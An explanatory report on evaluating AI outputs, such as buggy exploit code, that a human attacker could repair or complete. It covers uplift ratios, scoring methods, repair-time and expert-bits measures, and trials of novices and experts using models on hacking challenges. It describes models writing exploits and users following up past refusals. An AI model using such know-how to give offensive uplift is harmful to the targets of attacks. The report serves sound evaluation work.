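# Partially working AI outputs that a human attacker repairs or completes: how to assess them

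## What a partially working output is and why it is hard to assess

A partially working output is something an AI system produces that would help cause harm only after a person repairs, adapts or finishes it. Examples include attack code with a bug, a laboratory protocol that needs adjusting by hand, and an unconvincing forged recording. Developers decide how to release and restrict their AI models partly on the basis of what those models can produce, so testers have to decide how much weight to give such an output.

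In a hypothetical case, an AI model writes a program meant to break into an online shop through a flaw in the shop's software. When the user runs it, it stops with an error and the shop is unaffected. An attacker with ten years' experience reads the program, finds the mistake and has it working within an hour. A student who has never written such a program spends a week on it and gives up. A tester who only ran the program once and noted the error would not learn that the experienced attacker could repair it and the student could not.

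### From advice to artifact

Advice informs a person but leaves them to make or do everything themselves. An artifact is an output that an attacker uses directly to cause harm, such as code, a design or a forged recording. The shop program is an artifact, specifically an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to do what the system should not allow. Outputs range from plain advice to finished artifacts, and the shop example can illustrate the whole range.

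| Point on the range | What the model produces | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A description of the kind of flaw the shop's software has | Everything |
| Plan | A list of the stages of a break-in, in order | Make every tool and carry out every stage |
| Draft | A program with some parts written and others left blank | Write the missing parts, then test the whole |
| Faulty artifact | A complete program that stops with an error | Find the fault and correct it |
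| Artifact that works only in a test setting | A program that succeeds against a copy of the software with its protections switched off | Adapt it to a defended system |
| Artifact that works against a real target | A program that succeeds against the live shop | Choose the target and run it |
| Agent that deploys what it makes | An AI system that writes the program and runs it against the shop itself | Set the goal |

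The explanation and the plan are advice. The draft, the faulty program and the program that works only in a test setting are incomplete artifacts, meaning that they do not yet work for their harmful purpose but could after further work. The remaining work is the skill, time, equipment, access and testing they still need. The last row differs because an agent that acts on its own outputs may also repair them itself.

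The rows are in order, but the distances between them are not equal. "Faulty" covers both a program with one mistyped line and a program that nobody can repair because it relies on a flaw the shop's software does not have. A later row also does not always mean more danger. A correct explanation of a flaw that nobody knew about could be more useful to an experienced attacker than a broken program for a flaw that every defender fixed last year.

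The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating software flaws, has long included a rating for the state of the attack code. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* sets out the successive versions of that rating. An earlier version ran from "Unproven" (no code, or only a theory) through "Proof-of-Concept" and "Functional" to "High", where the code works every time or spreads by itself. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates a flaw but may not work against systems in real use. Its definition in the earlier version covered both the work that might remain and who could do it: the code "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker".

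The current version has dropped the distinction. Its three values, "Unreported", "Proof-of-Concept" and "Attacked", depend on whether exploit code is public and whether anyone has reported attacks or made tools that simplify them. These values may well be more useful to a company deciding what to patch first. They are of little help in assessing a program that a model wrote an hour ago for one user, because no public report of that program exists.

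American firearms law is a closer parallel because it has had to define when an unfinished weapon counts as a weapon. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule applying those words to kits of parts that buyers finish at home. To judge "readily", the agency considers how easy the job is, how much time, expertise and equipment it takes, and whether the buyer can get any other parts needed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the rule as a whole in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Its main example was a pistol kit that a beginner had finished in 21 minutes with common tools and public videos. The Court compared the kit with a starter gun, which the Act names as a weapon and which a person without special knowledge can convert in under an hour.

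The Court did not say at what point a kit becomes a weapon. It compared the difficulty to the puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain makes the difference. It accepted that some kits may be so incomplete or so hard to assemble that nobody could fairly call them weapons.

Two details of the rule carry over well to AI outputs. It excludes raw material, such as an unformed block of metal, that nobody could yet identify as part of a weapon. And according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), anyone who wants a ruling on an unfinished item must submit the templates, tools and instructions that the seller supplies with it. Someone who receives a faulty program from a model usually still has the model and can ask it about the error, so an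 assessor who looks only at the file is looking at less than the user has.

The firearms rule remains in dispute. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that it violates the Second Amendment because it runs against a colonial tradition of making guns at home, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) describes an injunction that protects one company and the members of one gun-rights group. The objection concerns the right to bear arms, so the list of factors is still as useful for describing remaining work. A more serious limit of the parallel is that the Court judged the kits by the work they would take a person with no special knowledge, whereas the shop program, which also took less than an hour to finish, needed an expert.

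### One output, several users

So the shop program's place in the table depends on who is using it. It is almost a working artifact for the experienced attacker, but hardly better than a plan for the student, and perhaps worse, because he cannot tell which parts to trust.

Attackers differ in more than skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and the time they are prepared to spend. Each could move the shop program up or down the range. A group can pass the file to a member who understands it. Someone with a copy of the shop's software can test repairs without alerting the shop. An attacker with money can hire help, and a student with a year to spare may finish a repair that a student with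 a week could not. In laboratory work, part of what is missing may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

A threat model states these assumptions, setting out who might attack, with what skill and resources, to what end and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), it asks developers to specify the tools, skills and resources an attack needs and the range of attackers they have in mind, from novices to organized groups known as advanced persistent threats. It also asks them to look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back most. A half-finished program matters a good deal if writing it was the bottleneck, but much less if the hard part was getting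 access to the shop's network.

Zhang complains that developers often leave the attacker implicit or describe him inconsistently. He wants them to settle on a description before testing starts, much as medical researchers file their analysis plan before a trial. This matters for incomplete artifacts because an assessor who picks the attacker after seeing the output can call the shop program harmless by assuming the attacker is the student, or dangerous by assuming he is the expert.

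### Uplift and thresholds

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with the other means available, but organizations define the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. "Uplift" figures from different organizations may therefore measure different things.

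Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is how well people perform with the model, and H is how well they perform with conventional tools alone, such as search engines and ordinary software. An HAI/H ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people can do the task only with the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as calling for the closest scrutiny.

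In the shop program example, U depends heavily on the choice of performance measure. Suppose the expert would have needed 40 hours to write the program from scratch. If the measure is whether he gets into the shop, U is 1, because he succeeds with or without the model. If the measure is speed, U is 40, because he took one hour instead of 40. The student fails with or without the model, so his U for success is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A study that recorded only success would therefore find no uplift for either of them, even though the model saved the expert 39 hours. Whether that saving matters depends on the threat model. It may matter little to a patient attacker with one target, but it would matter a lot to someone attacking hundreds of shops.

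A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' cybersecurity thresholds have mostly settled on two kinds of system. The first significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second carries out a whole attack with no human involved. The faulty shop program fits neither description because it did not help the student and needed the expert. The Forum observes that thresholds generally leave out highly skilled attackers, though there are exceptions. As of January 2026, for example, Microsoft's highest level could apply to a model that helps a well-resourced expert against hardened targets.

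Biology thresholds tend to be worded in terms of advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the critical level as specialized knowledge, troubleshooting or instruction that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill attackers need. An incomplete design can still count, but only if someone has worked out how much expertise or time it saves, and for whom.

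### Two errors of pass-or-fail scoring

Most tests of what a model can do set it a task and record whether it succeeded. Some also give partial credit, a score for the steps completed even when the whole task fails. *ClawForge* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents that operate a computer by typed commands, reports both. Its strict score is the share of tasks in which every required check passes. Its partial-credit score for a task is a weighted average of the checks:

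Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is the result of one check, from 0 to 1, and each w is that check's weight. If the shop program passed four of five equally weighted checks, its strict result would be a fail and its partial credit would be 0.8.

Counting the program as a failure does not account for the people who can finish it. The expert had it working in an hour, but it scored zero, the same as a page of nonsense would have. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a group of tests for AI systems that do research, similarly points out that a "fail" on an ordinary task can mean that an agent missed one requirement or many.

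Counting the program as a success, or as four-fifths of one, ignores people who cannot finish it, such as the student, to whom it is useless. *KWBench* (2026), which tests AI models on office work, guards against this error by giving zero to any answer that fails a mandatory requirement, however good the rest is, because a financial model with the wrong discount rate does damage no matter how well the text around it reads. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) likewise cautions that a high partial score can hide one fatal fault among many satisfied items. Red-teamers, who try to draw harmful material out of a model, can make the same mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as the harmful material appears, before anyone asks whether a user could do anything with it.

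The gate, which fails any output with a fatal fault, suits work that a client will use as it stands. An attacker, however, can edit the file and may be able to fix the fault. Partial credit measures only the part already done, not how hard the rest is to finish. A program could score 0.8 because one line is mistyped, or because it lacks a last step that most professionals couldn't complete.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, which would make it worse to dismiss an output that almost works than to take it too seriously. That seems right for weapons that could kill thousands. The case is weaker for everyday attack code, because defenders use the same capabilities to find and patch flaws, and restrictions prompted by programs that few attackers could use may also hinder defenders.

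To avoid both errors, an assessor has to answer three questions in order: what is missing from the output, who can supply it and with how much effort, and what difference the output makes compared with the means already available. The order matters because the assessor can't tell who is able to finish a program before knowing what is wrong with it, and can only compare it with other means for a particular person. The third answer can still overturn the first two. If a free public toolkit already includes a working exploit for the same flaw, the expert didn't need to spend an hour on repairs, and the student could have downloaded the toolkit.

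## Measuring the human work that remains

Knowing what is wrong with the shop program does not tell an assessor how long it would take someone to correct it. Evaluators can measure the remaining work in four ways: they can time the repair, give the model graded hints until it succeeds, record each time a person steps in, or calculate how much information an expert supplies. The table shows invented results for each method applied to the shop program.

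| Measure | What the assessor does | Possible result for the shop program |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair | Gives the program to a person of stated skill and times him until it works | One hour for the expert; unfinished after a week for the student |
| Graded hints | Gives the model more and more explicit hints until its program works | Works after the second of five hints |
| Interventions | Lets a person help the model as he likes and records what he does each time | Three: he reports two error messages and corrects one line |
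| Expert information | Has an expert choose among the model's proposed next steps and scores the choices in bits | 4.6 bits over three steps |

Only time to repair measures a person's work directly. The other metrics measure how much help the model needs, which isn't the same as human work, because a hint that an expert gives in seconds may rest on years of experience.

### Time to repair

Before timing a repair, the assessor has to decide who will attempt it and what counts as finished. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has published two studies of ordinary software that show how much those decisions affect the result.

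METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes by hand, each from a different task, and estimated how long a person would need to make them ready to merge into the project.

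None of the 15 changes was ready to use without repair. METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average. For the four changes that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the original 1.3 hours. These averages imply about 48 minutes for the 11 changes that failed, all of which got the core function wrong. If that is roughly right, even changes that scored zero on an automatic test saved developers more than a third of the work.

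The average repair time may be far off. METR calls the estimates very rough and subjective, and nobody timed the repairs. The reviewers could see what was missing because they compared the agent's code with the original developer's solution. A repairer without that solution first has to find the fault, which can take longer than correcting it. Four changes are also too few to support an average precise to the minute.

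In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which maintainers made the judgments. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. To measure how consistent the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests.

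The maintainers also rated how far each change had progressed toward acceptance, and the 47 human changes averaged about 90%. Experienced reviewers could evidently consider work nearly done and still reject it, which is a reason not to let an expert's opinion decide when a repair is finished. For attack code, the assessor can use a more objective end point, such as whether the program gets into a test copy of the shop.

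METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise their work after comments.

Neither study gives a repair time that an assessor could apply to attack code. The figures are too high in one respect. Of the four changes that passed the tests in 2025, three had no fault in their core function, and their main problems were inadequate tests and documentation and incorrect formatting. An attacker who wants to break into one shop doesn't need tidy code, so a program in that state might need no more work from him.

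They are too low in another respect. METR's agent worked in a prepared copy of a well-documented project, with the necessary software already installed. The attacker's program has to work against a shop whose software version, settings and defenses he may not know, and each trial against the live site could give him away. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences is larger.

A timed repair test also needs a rule for participants who never finish. If an expert finishes in one hour and a student gives up after a week, leaving out the student makes the average repair time one hour. Assessors should therefore report the share of participants who finished within a set limit alongside the time they took.

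### Hints and interventions

To use graded hints, the assessor writes them in advance, from a slight hint to nearly the whole answer, and reveals them one at a time until the model succeeds. *TRACE* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents that do research, has a score of this type for how much outside support an agent needs to succeed. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who distinguished what a learner can do alone from what they can do with help. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI agents, has a related mode that guides the agent through each exercise by subtasks.

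Hints can distinguish between two models whose programs both score zero. A model that succeeds after a small hint was closer to a working program than one that needs nearly the whole answer. But hint levels are not evenly spaced. The third hint may add only one detail to the second, while the fourth gives away the central idea. An average hint level across many tasks therefore has no clear meaning.

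The hints also assume a particular route to the answer. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a 2024 blog post, gives an example from a related method that scores a task stage by stage. The testers expected a model to solve a problem in kilometers per hour, but it worked in marathons per hour. A hint about kilometers would not have helped, however close the model was to the answer.

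A more basic difficulty is that whoever writes the hints already knows the solution. The student with the faulty shop program has nobody to give him the second hint. A low hint level shows that a little knowledge would be enough to complete the program, but it doesn't show whether a given attacker has that knowledge.

Recording interventions is closer to how people use a model. A person works with the model toward the goal, and the assessor notes each time the person steps in. The number of interventions is a poor measure, partly because it depends on temperament. An impatient helper might interrupt five times where a patient one waits and interrupts once. Interventions also differ in how much information they give the model. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), participants played a human expert who answers an AI agent's questions and accepts or rejects its plans. A rejection that includes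 the relevant fact lets the agent repair its plan without asking about it. "No" and "No, the shop changed its software in March" each count as one intervention, but only the second supplies a fact the model lacked.

The kind of intervention matters more than the number. A student with no skill can repeatedly paste error messages back into the conversation, but recognizing that a message is misleading takes experience. Sorting interventions by the skill they require helps an assessor learn something about who could have made them, which neither a count nor a hint level provides.

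Participants in the same study could not be experts in every field, so they received notes containing the facts an expert would know. This makes sense for testing how well an agent asks questions. In a measurement of remaining work, however, the notes would remove the difficulty being studied, which is that the student does not have them.

### Expert bits

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes a way to express an expert's help as a single number. It divides a task into stages and starts the agent at the beginning of each one. The expert helps only at stages where the agent has failed all ten unguided runs.

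At each step of such a stage, according to the blog post, the agent proposes several possible next actions. The evaluators remove duplicates and list the rest in order, with the action that the model was most likely to take at the top. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that he expects to make progress. If he picks the action at position i, the cost of his help is:

bits = log₂(i(i + 1))

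A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The formula gives the top action a one-in-two chance of being the useful one, the second a one-in-six chance, the third a one-in-twelve chance, and so on. Picking a less likely action gives the model more information, so picking the top action counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the sixteenth as about 8.1.

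The evaluators add up the bits across all steps. If the expert working on the shop program picks the first action, then the second, then the first again, his help comes to 1 + 2.6 + 1 = 4.6 bits. They also convert this into an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding alone by multiplying the chances for each pick: 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/24, or about 4%.

Counting the bits of assistance a model needs is appealing because the count changes gradually, whereas a test result jumps from fail to pass. In a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong described the hope of plotting this count over time to predict when models would be able to do a dangerous task unaided.

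The blog post reports a test of the expert method on ten small tasks for which its writers had measured the true success rate by running the agent 100 times. The easiest task was to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the method estimated 0.4%. On the hardest task, the agent succeeded in 1% of runs and the method estimated 0.8%, a higher success rate than it gave the easiest task.

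The cause is the formula, which adds one bit for each step even when the expert only approves the model's first choice. Ten obvious steps therefore add ten bits, which converts to a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024), a paper on the same work, reports that the method underestimated success on every task, so it is more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

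The score also has smaller problems. It depends heavily on which expert does the choosing, and it comes without a margin of error. The averages in the post's test exclude any run that the expert could not steer to success, because such a run would require an infinite number of bits.

As an alternative, the post suggests that the expert count how many of the proposed actions would make progress, which gives an estimated success rate for each step. On a script-debugging task that the agent solved 30% of the time, counting actions gave an estimate of 30%, while the bits method gave 5%. Counting was less accurate on another task, giving 24% when the agent's true success rate was 58%.

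Better calibration would not be enough to measure the remaining work, because bits measure only how much information the expert's choices gave the model. They don't measure how long he took to choose, and reading sixteen proposals at every step could take him longer than writing the step himself. They also don't show whether someone less expert could have chosen correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of the Google DeepMind tests, still includes expert bits as an option, with sixteen proposed actions per step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) returns to the 2024 results but analyzes the record of failed runs and mentions the bits only as background. Neither shows a developer basing a decision on a bit score, so expert bits are safer to treat as an early proposal than as established practice.

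The reanalysis is also relevant to human help in another way. For a four-stage task on which the agent failed all ten runs at every stage, it calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if the agent keeps each stage it has completed. Both figures hold at 97.5% confidence.

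A person who repairs a program keeps the parts that work, like the agent that keeps its progress. He may be in a better position than that agent, because the calculation assumes that no attempt in real use is more likely to succeed than the attempts in the test, and an expert's guidance would break that assumption. Forty failures by an agent working alone are weak evidence about what it could do with a skilled partner.

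### Expected time when the output may fail

Hours have an advantage over hints, interventions and bits, which is that an assessor can compare them with the hours an attacker would need without the model. OpenAI researchers made this comparison for legitimate office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare models' work with that of human experts. They then estimated the time that a professional would need if he tried the model once, reviewed the result and did the job himself whenever it was not good enough:

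E = M + R + (1 − w)H

H is the time it takes to do the task without the model, M is the time the model takes, and R is the time it takes to review the model's work. The variable w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the human expert's. Across 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes.

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the professionals, but it won only 39% of comparisons with theirs. Once Patwardhan and colleagues added the time for reviewing and redoing work, a professional using GPT-5 took about 360 minutes a task, only 1.12 times faster than without it. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the professional was slower than without the model. These models are now more than a year old, and a higher win rate would save more time, but the professional would still have to spend time reviewing every task's output.

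The paper calls this approach "try 1 time, then fix it", but the last term of the formula is the full time needed to redo the task. An output that falls short therefore counts as worthless, the same error as in pass-or-fail scoring. That assumption is often wrong even in the paper's own data. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

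A small change adapts the formula to repair:

E = C + (1 − p)F

Here C is the time spent using the model and reviewing its output, p is the chance that the output works as delivered, and F is the time the person needs when it does not. F depends on the person. Suppose using the model and reviewing the program takes 1.5 hours, the program works 30% of the time, a repair takes 3 hours, and writing the program from scratch takes 10 hours.

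| Person | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can repair the program | 1.5 + 0.7 × 3 | 3.6 hours |
| Cannot repair it but can write his own | 1.5 + 0.7 × 10 | 8.5 hours |
| Can do neither | No further work possible | 30% chance of a working program |

Each of the two skilled people would need 10 hours without the model. With the same 30% score, the model saves 6.4 hours for the person who can repair its outputs and 1.5 hours for the person who has to start again. Most of the 6.4 hours saved comes from outputs that a pass-or-fail test would record as failures.

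The example assumes that every faulty program is repairable. If half of them can't be repaired, and the repairer spends 3 hours on each of those before he finds out and starts from scratch, his expected time rises from 3.6 hours to 7.1. With these numbers, attempting a repair saves time on average only if more than 30% of the faulty programs are repairable. A study that times only the successful repairs would leave out the time spent on failed ones.

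People can also ask the model to try again, a case that Patwardhan and colleagues include. With the invented numbers, a person who keeps generating and reviewing new programs until one works needs 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 hours on average, which is slower than repairing but much faster than starting from scratch. Retrying also helps a person who can neither repair a program nor write one from scratch, because the chance that at least one program works rises to 66% after three attempts.

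That 66% is right only if the attempts are independent and the person can tell which of his three programs works. The attempts are probably not independent, because a model that gets something wrong about the shop's software once is likely to get it wrong again.

### The cost of checking

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a study of AI agents, separates these two parts of success. An agent can find a correct answer and fail to submit it, so its chance of success is the chance that it finds at least one correct answer multiplied by the chance that it then submits a correct one. The same holds for a person choosing among several outputs. If the student generates three programs and picks one at random, his chance of picking a working program is 30%, the same as if he had generated only one.

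With attack code, the attacker can run each program and see what happens instead of picking one at random. This makes checking faster than in fields where a test takes weeks, but he still needs a copy of the shop's software if he wants to avoid alerting the shop.

Checking takes more work when the model's output is a claim that a flaw exists. The best evidence comes from defenders who tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic said the model had found tens of thousands of flaws across nearly every operating system. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* collects several of the defenders' accounts. The security company Palo Alto Networks used Mythos and two other models and found 75 flaws, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false positives, meaning the reported problem was not real. Daniel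 Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used program curl, said Mythos had found one minor flaw in its code, several false positives and an issue the project considered insignificant.

XBOW, which sells automated security testing, judged Mythos very strong at examining source code but weaker at confirming that an exploit worked. It also found that the model sometimes overstated a flaw's practical importance. Cisco called the claims of frontier models in general "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". It got better results by instructing its systems to make checkable claims and then check them.

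These are companies' accounts of their own experience, some from firms that sell security products, and none is a controlled study. They also differ widely. curl's code has been examined so heavily that it probably has few flaws left to find, which would lower the share of genuine reports however good the model is. Palo Alto Networks' 30% fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching, but an outside attacker may not have that kind of access to the target.

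The time defenders spend checking reports may also overstate the time attackers would need. A defender who receives 100 reports, 30 of them false, has to check them all, because any of the other 70 could let someone in. An attacker can stop at the first flaw he can exploit. Axios quotes Lee Klarich, the chief product officer of Palo Alto Networks, as saying that attackers will not face the same learning curve, because they are already experts in exploiting software.

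Klarich's point applies to the experienced attacker but gives no reason to expect the same of the student, who may spend days on a false report because he cannot tell it from a real one. An assessor should therefore record checking separately from repair, noting how long each person took to judge the output and whether he judged it correctly. Correctness matters because someone who discards a working program gains nothing from it, even if it needed no repair.

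## Finding out who can finish AI-written attack code

The experienced attacker and the student in the shop example are invented. To learn how many real people could finish such a program, researchers can run experiments or study recorded attacks. In an experiment, they can see who failed as well as who succeeded, but only on practice systems. Recorded attacks show what criminals did to real targets, but investigators see only the cases that left evidence.

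### Experiments with novices and skilled users

The main controlled evidence is a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

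The trial compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. It had no group of expert attackers, so it is relevant to the student in the shop example and people somewhat more skilled than him, but not to the experienced attacker.

The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of linked steps leading to a finished attack. On the easiest chain, the share of novices who completed every step was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without. The difference was 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

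A rough calculation suggests that the trial was too small to measure these gains precisely. If the two skill groups were equally large, each had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 39 is about 22 points, so an 18-point gain is compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of 40 points. The gains of novices and technical participants differed by only 13 points, and the margin of error on that comparison is about 31. The results therefore weakly suggest that novices gain more, and they provide no firm evidence against a large gain for either group.

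Novices got the most help with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the models gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than simply improving their performance at every step. The pattern could reflect students who get as far as a faulty program and then stop, or students who never get a program, and completion rates can't distinguish the two.

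Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. If AI helped some slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make the speed gain look smaller.

Two conditions of the trial limit how far its results apply to attackers today. Half the people with AI met a refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so the results reflect models with working safeguards. Participants also used the models as chatbots rather than as agents. When RAND later gave an AI agent the same challenges, it solved each in under an hour (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

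In contrast, a comparison by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, suggests that the most skilled teams gain most from AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes results from a three-day competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Across all skill levels, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

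Hack The Box did not randomly assign which teams used AI, so those teams may have differed from the others in other ways. It also counted tasks completed in a fixed time, whereas RAND's main measure was completion, which misses any time saved by people who would have finished anyway.

### Skill with models and skill in security

"Novice" can mean someone new to security or someone new to AI models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) measured experience with security and experience with AI separately among 41 people in a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at a university. Players in these competitions attack practice systems to find hidden strings of text. The 17 challenges were new, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants had an assistant that ran Claude models, and the researchers kept its chat logs.

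Participants said the assistant's common faults included non-working code, flawed reasoning, invented facts and refusals. Most rated its solutions moderate or low for completeness and correctness. Yet 64% of those who reported low security skill and high AI skill got intermediate to high scores, and 91% solved more than one challenge. Of those who reported neither skill, 85% solved one challenge or none. Two of the three people who reported at least intermediate security skill but little AI skill also solved one or none.

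These results suggest that a person who can't repair a model's faulty work by hand can still finish it if he knows how to get the model to repair it. However, the groups are small, and the measure of AI skill partly reflects security practice. Tang and colleagues asked people how many security challenges they had solved with AI and counted more than five as high. Someone who has solved six has practiced on security problems, even if he rates his own knowledge as low. A person who uses a chatbot every day for office work would have counted as having no AI skill.

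Before the competition, most participants said they would want to understand code before running it. But in the chat logs, the median time between the assistant's suggestion and the participant's reply with the result was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after review. Even skilled players mostly ran the code and pasted back the output.

The challenge author read a sample of the logs and found that players with little security knowledge did badly on hard challenges when they used the assistant. They gave it too little information at the start, then kept revising an approach that could not succeed. Better players told the assistant what they suspected and passed on details it could not see, such as a deliberate delay in a server's response.

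Some of the weakest players asked for the whole solution again and again. This succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. These players stayed in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier failed answers, so the attempts were not independent. They probably also repeated the request most on the hardest challenges, which would lower the success rate of any approach.

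One participant with no experience in any of the competition's subjects asked the assistant to explain things, used the explanations in the next request and solved several challenges. Tang and colleagues found that other beginners who asked questions and persisted also outscored their peers. A novice may therefore get somewhat better at repairing code over a week, and an hour-long test would miss that improvement.

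Experts also completed a model's partial work in the study. An AI agent had solved 12 of the 17 challenges alone. Its developers returned to the five failures, watched the agent work and stepped in where they thought it would help. They solved two more, which raised the agent's score from 4,900 points to 5,700, higher than any human team's.

In one of the two, the agent had tried to run a program that needed a screen in an environment without one, and used up its budget trying to fix the problem. A person experienced in reverse engineering helped three times, and the agent did the rest of the work. He told the agent to read the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look more widely through the code.

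So the agent's failed run was quite useful to someone with the right experience, who needed to add only a few pieces of guidance. But the helpers had built the agent and knew in advance which challenges it had failed. Even with these advantages, they left three of the five challenges unsolved.

### Tests by security companies

Forescout, a security company, ran similar tests with a human helper in 2025 and without one in 2026. In 2025 it tried 50 models, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. Only three contributed to one that worked reliably, and they needed a lot of effort from the user. A researcher worked through the task by hand while the model gave instructions. In 2026 Forescout gave eight newer models a single request and access to a computer, then let them work alone. Four wrote a working exploit for the simpler of two practice programs, and two of those also succeeded on the harder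 one.

One of the other four models refused. The remaining three found the flaw in the simpler program, but their proof-of-concept code could only crash it. A crash is enough for an attacker who wants to take the shop offline, but one who wants its customer records may still need the hardest part of the exploit.

In 2025 a researcher working with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got a working exploit for the harder program. In 2026 the newer Gemini 3 Pro, working alone, found the flaw but failed to exploit it. Forescout suggests that the researcher's corrections in 2025 kept small mistakes from spoiling the attempt. In 2026 its staff saw models get distracted by fixing minor errors in commands and abandon their original plan.

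If that explanation is right, a little human correction made up for a weaker model. But Forescout changed the model and the way of working at the same time, so we can't tell from its comparison how much each mattered. Its researchers also wrote the requests as an inexperienced attacker might. Professionals can't easily stop recognizing wrong answers, though, so the 2025 results may overstate what a real beginner could do.

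In a 2025 experiment for the security company Trend Micro, Flores, Huq and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a published analysis of a spying group's malware and asked for code that behaved the same way (*Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*). The code resembled the original malware as far as the analysis had described it, but it was imperfect. Flores and colleagues concluded that someone with technical expertise would still have to turn it into a working tool.

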